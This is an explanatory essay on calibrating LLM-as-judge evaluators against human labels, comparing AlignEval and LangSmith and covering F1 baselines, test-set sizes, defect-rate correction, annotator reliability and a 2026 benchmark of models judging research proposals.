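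LangChain puts the steps in a different order, however. It starts by selecting criteria, such as correctness and conciseness for a chat app, then moves on to choosing data and grading it. The difference is smaller in practice, because the detailed wording can still come from the data. In LangChain's guide to the feature, *Improving LLM-as-judge evaluators using human feedback*, a user building a new evaluator starts by entering a short name such as "correctness" or "hallucination". They label at least 20 examples before testing the evaluator's prompt, and then refine the prompt by studying the disagreements.

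A user who chooses a dimension before labeling loses the chance to find out which one to measure. Someone who has already chosen correctness will read each output for factual errors, and may not notice that customers keep getting accurate answers to questions they didn't ask. A team can also choose criteria like correctness and conciseness without opening the data, which is the habit Yan set out to break. The advantage of choosing first is that the labels all refer to the same thing. An accurate but badly written summary passes for correctness, and the mixed labels that AlignEval permits are less likely.

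LangSmith's score is also cruder because it uses plain accuracy, which can hide missed defects. Balancing the labels, as the guide advises, reduces this problem. The guide also warns about overfitting, but it suggests adding more labelled examples and testing again, without a separate test set.

Labelling before running the evaluator also prevents the evaluator's answer from swaying the person, a benefit both tools can preserve. Other workflows lose this benefit. In LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge*, people start by annotating scores that the evaluator has already given. Potato's *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, the documentation for an annotation tool, describes a mode that shows people the evaluator's verdict beside their own label as they annotate. This is convenient, but agreement measured that way may partly reflect people deferring to the evaluator.

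Yan has since moved closer to LangChain's order. His November 2025 instructions start with labelling whether each output meets "our evaluation criteria", such as faithfulness or relevance, so the team names a dimension before it starts labelling. He doesn't explain the change or say that he has abandoned his earlier advice. A team can combine the two orders by reading a batch of outputs with no fixed idea of what it will find, then picking a dimension and labelling a fresh batch for that alone. This takes more reading than either tool requires, but the team can discover its criteria from the outputs and still have labels that measure only one dimension.

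## What the agreement scores show

Yan has published one result from AlignEval's optimiser. The evaluator started with an F1 of 0.571, reached 0.722 on the development set at the fifth trial, and then scored 0.727 on the test set. Yan describes the two sets as having 25 rows each. A poor evaluator can also score about 0.72, so these scores don't establish that the optimised evaluator is good. The close match between the last two scores does suggest that it didn't overfit, since overfitting would usually lower the test score.

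### F1 needs a baseline

Suppose a person has labelled 100 outputs, 50 as defects and 50 as good. Evaluator A makes a fair attempt to tell them apart, while evaluator B marks every output as a defect without reading it.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 30 | 50 |
| False positives | 10 | 50 |
| False negatives | 20 | 0 |
| True negatives | 40 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.50 |
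| Recall | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0 |

Kappa and balanced accuracy distinguish A from B, but F1 alone can't. Balanced accuracy, the metric that Collot and colleagues prefer, is 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B.

If Yan's sets were balanced, his evaluator started below the 0.667 that B scores without any skill and finished only slightly above it. His to-do list includes a "balanced val-test split", which could mean either an even mix of labels or two sets that resemble each other. The text of his article doesn't give the four counts.

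Some of the counts can still be worked out from F1, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). With exactly 25 rows, only 13 true positives and 10 errors give an F1 that rounds to 0.722. That leaves two true negatives, so the evaluator was right on 15 rows. If about half the rows were defects, all 10 errors must have been false alarms. The evaluator would then have failed 23 of the 25 rows, with a kappa of about 0.17, while failing all 25 would have given an F1 of 0.684. If the set had 15 or more defects, failing every row would have given a higher F1 than the optimised evaluator's.

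The test score is more ambiguous. On a balanced set of 25 rows, 0.727 means the evaluator was right on either 16 rows (a kappa of about 0.3) or 19 (about 0.5). The evaluator had just marked 23 of 25 development rows as fails and was probably still failing most rows, so 16 is more likely.

This analysis assumes that the sets have exactly 25 rows, as Yan describes, and it covers a single run of a feature he called an early beta. Still, an optimiser that targets F1 could plausibly go wrong in this way, because when the labels are balanced, it can raise a weak F1 just by finding a prompt that fails more outputs. A user could check for this by comparing the result with the score for failing everything and by looking at the kappa that the app already displays.

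### How many defects the test set needs

Even a well-chosen metric is unreliable on a small test set. Only the defects count towards recall, so the margin of error depends on how many of them there are, and not on the total number of rows. The usual approximation for a 95% margin is

1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of defects).

| Defects in the test set | Margin if true recall is 0.75 | Range |
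|---|---|---|
| 12 | ± 0.25 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 25 | ± 0.17 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 50 | ± 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.87 |

A balanced test set of 25 rows has about 12 defects. An evaluator that catches three quarters of all defects could easily catch from half to nearly all of them, and each one changes the measured recall by about eight percentage points. Most prompt edits won't make a large enough difference to detect with a test set this small.

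Yan's November 2025 advice improves on this less than you might expect from the larger dataset. With 50 to 100 fails and a quarter of the labels held back, the final check includes only about 12 to 25 fails. Holding back half would double that number, and seems a better use of the labels when the development work is editing a prompt by hand.

Collecting 50 fails is hard if the product rarely fails. Yan has had success generating them with smaller, less capable models, which make mistakes without being prompted to. He prefers this to the popular method of asking a strong model to write defects on purpose, because he finds those defects either too exaggerated or too subtle. This seems sensible, but a weak model's mistakes may be easier to spot than those of the product's model, which would make the measured recall too high.

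He also suggests running a reasonably precise evaluator on unlabelled outputs and having people label the likely failures first. That works for the development set, but in a test set it would inflate recall, because reviewers would never see the defects the evaluator missed.

Yan prefers one evaluator per dimension, which makes each evaluator easier to test and shows which dimension is holding the product back. It also lets a team treat some dimensions as conditions for launch and others as long-term goals. But small errors add up when an output must pass every evaluator. If five evaluators each wrongly flag 5% of good outputs, and their mistakes are independent, together they fail about 23% of the outputs that are good on every dimension.

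The combined verdict therefore needs its own check against human labels. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does this for a pipeline that merges several LLM judgments into each final label. The researchers compared the final labels with the verdicts of four people and two AI models, because most of the individual decisions could be right but combined incorrectly.

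### From verdicts to a defect rate

Yan gives an example of a product that must have a defect rate below 5%. If 3% of 200 sampled outputs are defective, the 95% interval is 3% ± 2.4 points, so the team can't yet be confident that it has met the requirement. With the same defect rate in 400 outputs, the interval shrinks to ± 1.7 points, and the product passes. This calculation accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the evaluator's verdicts are correct.

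On a balanced test set, an evaluator with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would have a precision of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.75, which Yan would call excellent. On 1,000 outputs with a true defect rate of 3%, the same evaluator would catch 24 of the 30 defects but also flag about 48 of the 970 good outputs. Two thirds of its flags would be false alarms, and it would report a defect rate of 7.25%, so a product that meets the 5% requirement would appear to miss it. Evaluating more outputs would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the overestimate.

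An evaluator can also underestimate the rate. With a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.01, it would report a true rate of 6% as about 4.5%, and the team would launch a product that should have failed.

If a team knows both error rates, it can undo the distortion:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

In the first example, this gives (0.0725 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adapts it to LLM evaluators. The paper adds a confidence interval that accounts for the error rates being estimated from a limited number of labels. In one of its examples, the evaluator passes 30% of all outputs, catches 70% of the defects and correctly passes 90% of the good outputs. An interval narrower than 10 percentage points then requires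 about 200 labelled outputs, even with unlimited evaluator verdicts.

When a product has few defects, nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the false positive rate, which a team can measure only on good outputs. Yan mainly advises collecting fails, which helps measure recall but does little to reduce this uncertainty. If his 50-row test set had 12 defects and 38 good outputs, the corrected rate in the first example would be 3%, plus or minus about nine percentage points.

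The team may get a better estimate of the defect rate by counting defects in a labeled sample than by using the evaluator. If it labels 200 randomly chosen outputs, the count gives the true rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct the evaluator's estimate gives a margin of about 4.2 points, no matter how many outputs the evaluator has judged. The evaluator is worth using when the team can measure its error rates once and reuse them for dozens of later versions of the product.

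That reuse is where the correction is most likely to fail. The reuse is valid if the evaluator's mistakes depend only on whether an output is good or bad, not on which model wrote it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having two LLM judges mark answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Fiedler measured judge quality with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate and is also the denominator of the correction formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is guessing.

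The judges did about as well with one model's answers as with the other's on mathematics questions, but not on biology questions. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Applying one set of error rates to both models in biology, the harder of the two subjects, produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign, making the better model look worse. Fiedler explains that the correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the models. In some simulations, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

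Fiedler chose the two subjects to contrast a mild case with a severe one, so a reversal may be uncommon. But Yan's example of a quick experiment, a one-line change that moves a product from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, changes which model writes the outputs. It is safer to label a fresh sample from the new version and check that the evaluator's error rates have not changed.

An alternative called PPI++ starts with the defect rate in a hand-labelled sample of the new version, then adjusts it using the difference between the evaluator's reported rates on the full set and on that sample. It performed better than the Rogan-Gladen formula in Fiedler's simulations. However, every version needs its own labels, so the evaluator saves less work than it was meant to.

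### How good the human labels are

Every score so far depends on the person's label being correct, which Yan doubts. He says he often sees a kappa as low as 0.2 to 0.3 between human annotators, and that people can miss up to half of the defects because they tire after a few hundred samples. These figures come from his experience, and he publishes no data to support them. People's criteria may also change while they label, which would make their early and late labels inconsistent.

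If he is right, agreement with one person's labels is weak evidence that an evaluator is accurate. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are defects, and a tired reviewer notices only 25 of them and fails no good outputs. A perfect evaluator flags all 50, but measured against the reviewer's labels, its precision and kappa are both 0.50. An evaluator that flags only the 25 defects the reviewer noticed gets a perfect score, so an optimiser using these labels would select it over the accurate one.

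Yan argues that "the benchmark is human performance, not perfection". When stakeholders demand accuracy above 90%, he reminds them that human annotators rarely achieve it. He would count an evaluator as a success if it had higher recall and consistency than people. In his view, the main benefit is scale rather than accuracy.

This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use an evaluator. But scoring an evaluator against a team's annotators can't show that it has better recall than they do, because any defect it catches that they missed counts as a false alarm. The team needs more accurate labels for at least some rows. For example, a second reader could label those rows, and an expert could settle the differences.

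When defects are rare, two reviewers can agree on 90% of outputs and still have a low kappa. If each flags 6 outputs in 100 and they have only 2 of those in common, they agree on 92 outputs but disagree on 8 of the 10 that at least one of them flagged, and their kappa is 0.29.

Yan's labels for kappa have also become more generous. He called 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" in his 2024 review and "substantial" in November 2025, without explaining the change. Evaluator A in the first example has a kappa of 0.40 and misses 20 of 50 defects. Whether that agreement is substantial depends on how the defects affect users, so the counts are more informative than the label.

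Raters can disagree even when they aren't tired. Two careful people may differ over whether a comment is toxic because it depends on the cultural context, and there may be no single right answer for an evaluator to match. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from lapses of attention and from forced choices, where a rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable but has to pick one. People and LLMs may choose differently in such cases, so an evaluator's agreement score can fall because it resolves an ambiguity differently from the raters, or rise because it shares their habits.

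Their remedy is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, and to judge the evaluator against the spread of answers. They tested this by having five commercial LLMs rate the toxicity of online comments. When they chose an evaluator the usual way, by its agreement with a single label per comment, it performed roughly a third worse than the one they chose with their own method. People disagree unusually often about toxicity, so the difference would probably be smaller for factual consistency.

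AlignEval has only pass and fail buttons, so people must choose one even when an output is borderline. For comparisons between two outputs, Yan recommends allowing ties, because forcing people to pick a winner between near-identical outputs "introduces noise". The same argument applies to borderline outputs. An "unclear" button would be easy to add, and the team could then report agreement separately for the clear rows.

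### Whether stronger models still need checking

The models that AlignEval offered at release are now more than two years old, but a benchmark from August 2026 gives a reason to check newer models against human labels too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

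Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents but scored near chance here. Every model tested except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing could plausibly produce. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models means little.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to biases that could affect any evaluator. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

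The human figure also needs care. Ten researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed with held-out colleagues only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement rose to 68% only among judgments they made with strong confidence afterwards. The benchmark then kept pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, which brought the estimate to 77%. The models didn't discuss the proposals, and in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over.

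Judging research proposals is much harder than the pass-or-fail checks that AlignEval was built for. A reader can usually tell by looking whether a summary contradicts its article, and even the small models that Atasoy and colleagues tested matched most of the human labels on that task. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge a particular kind of output. A team with labelled rows can check a new model on them in minutes.
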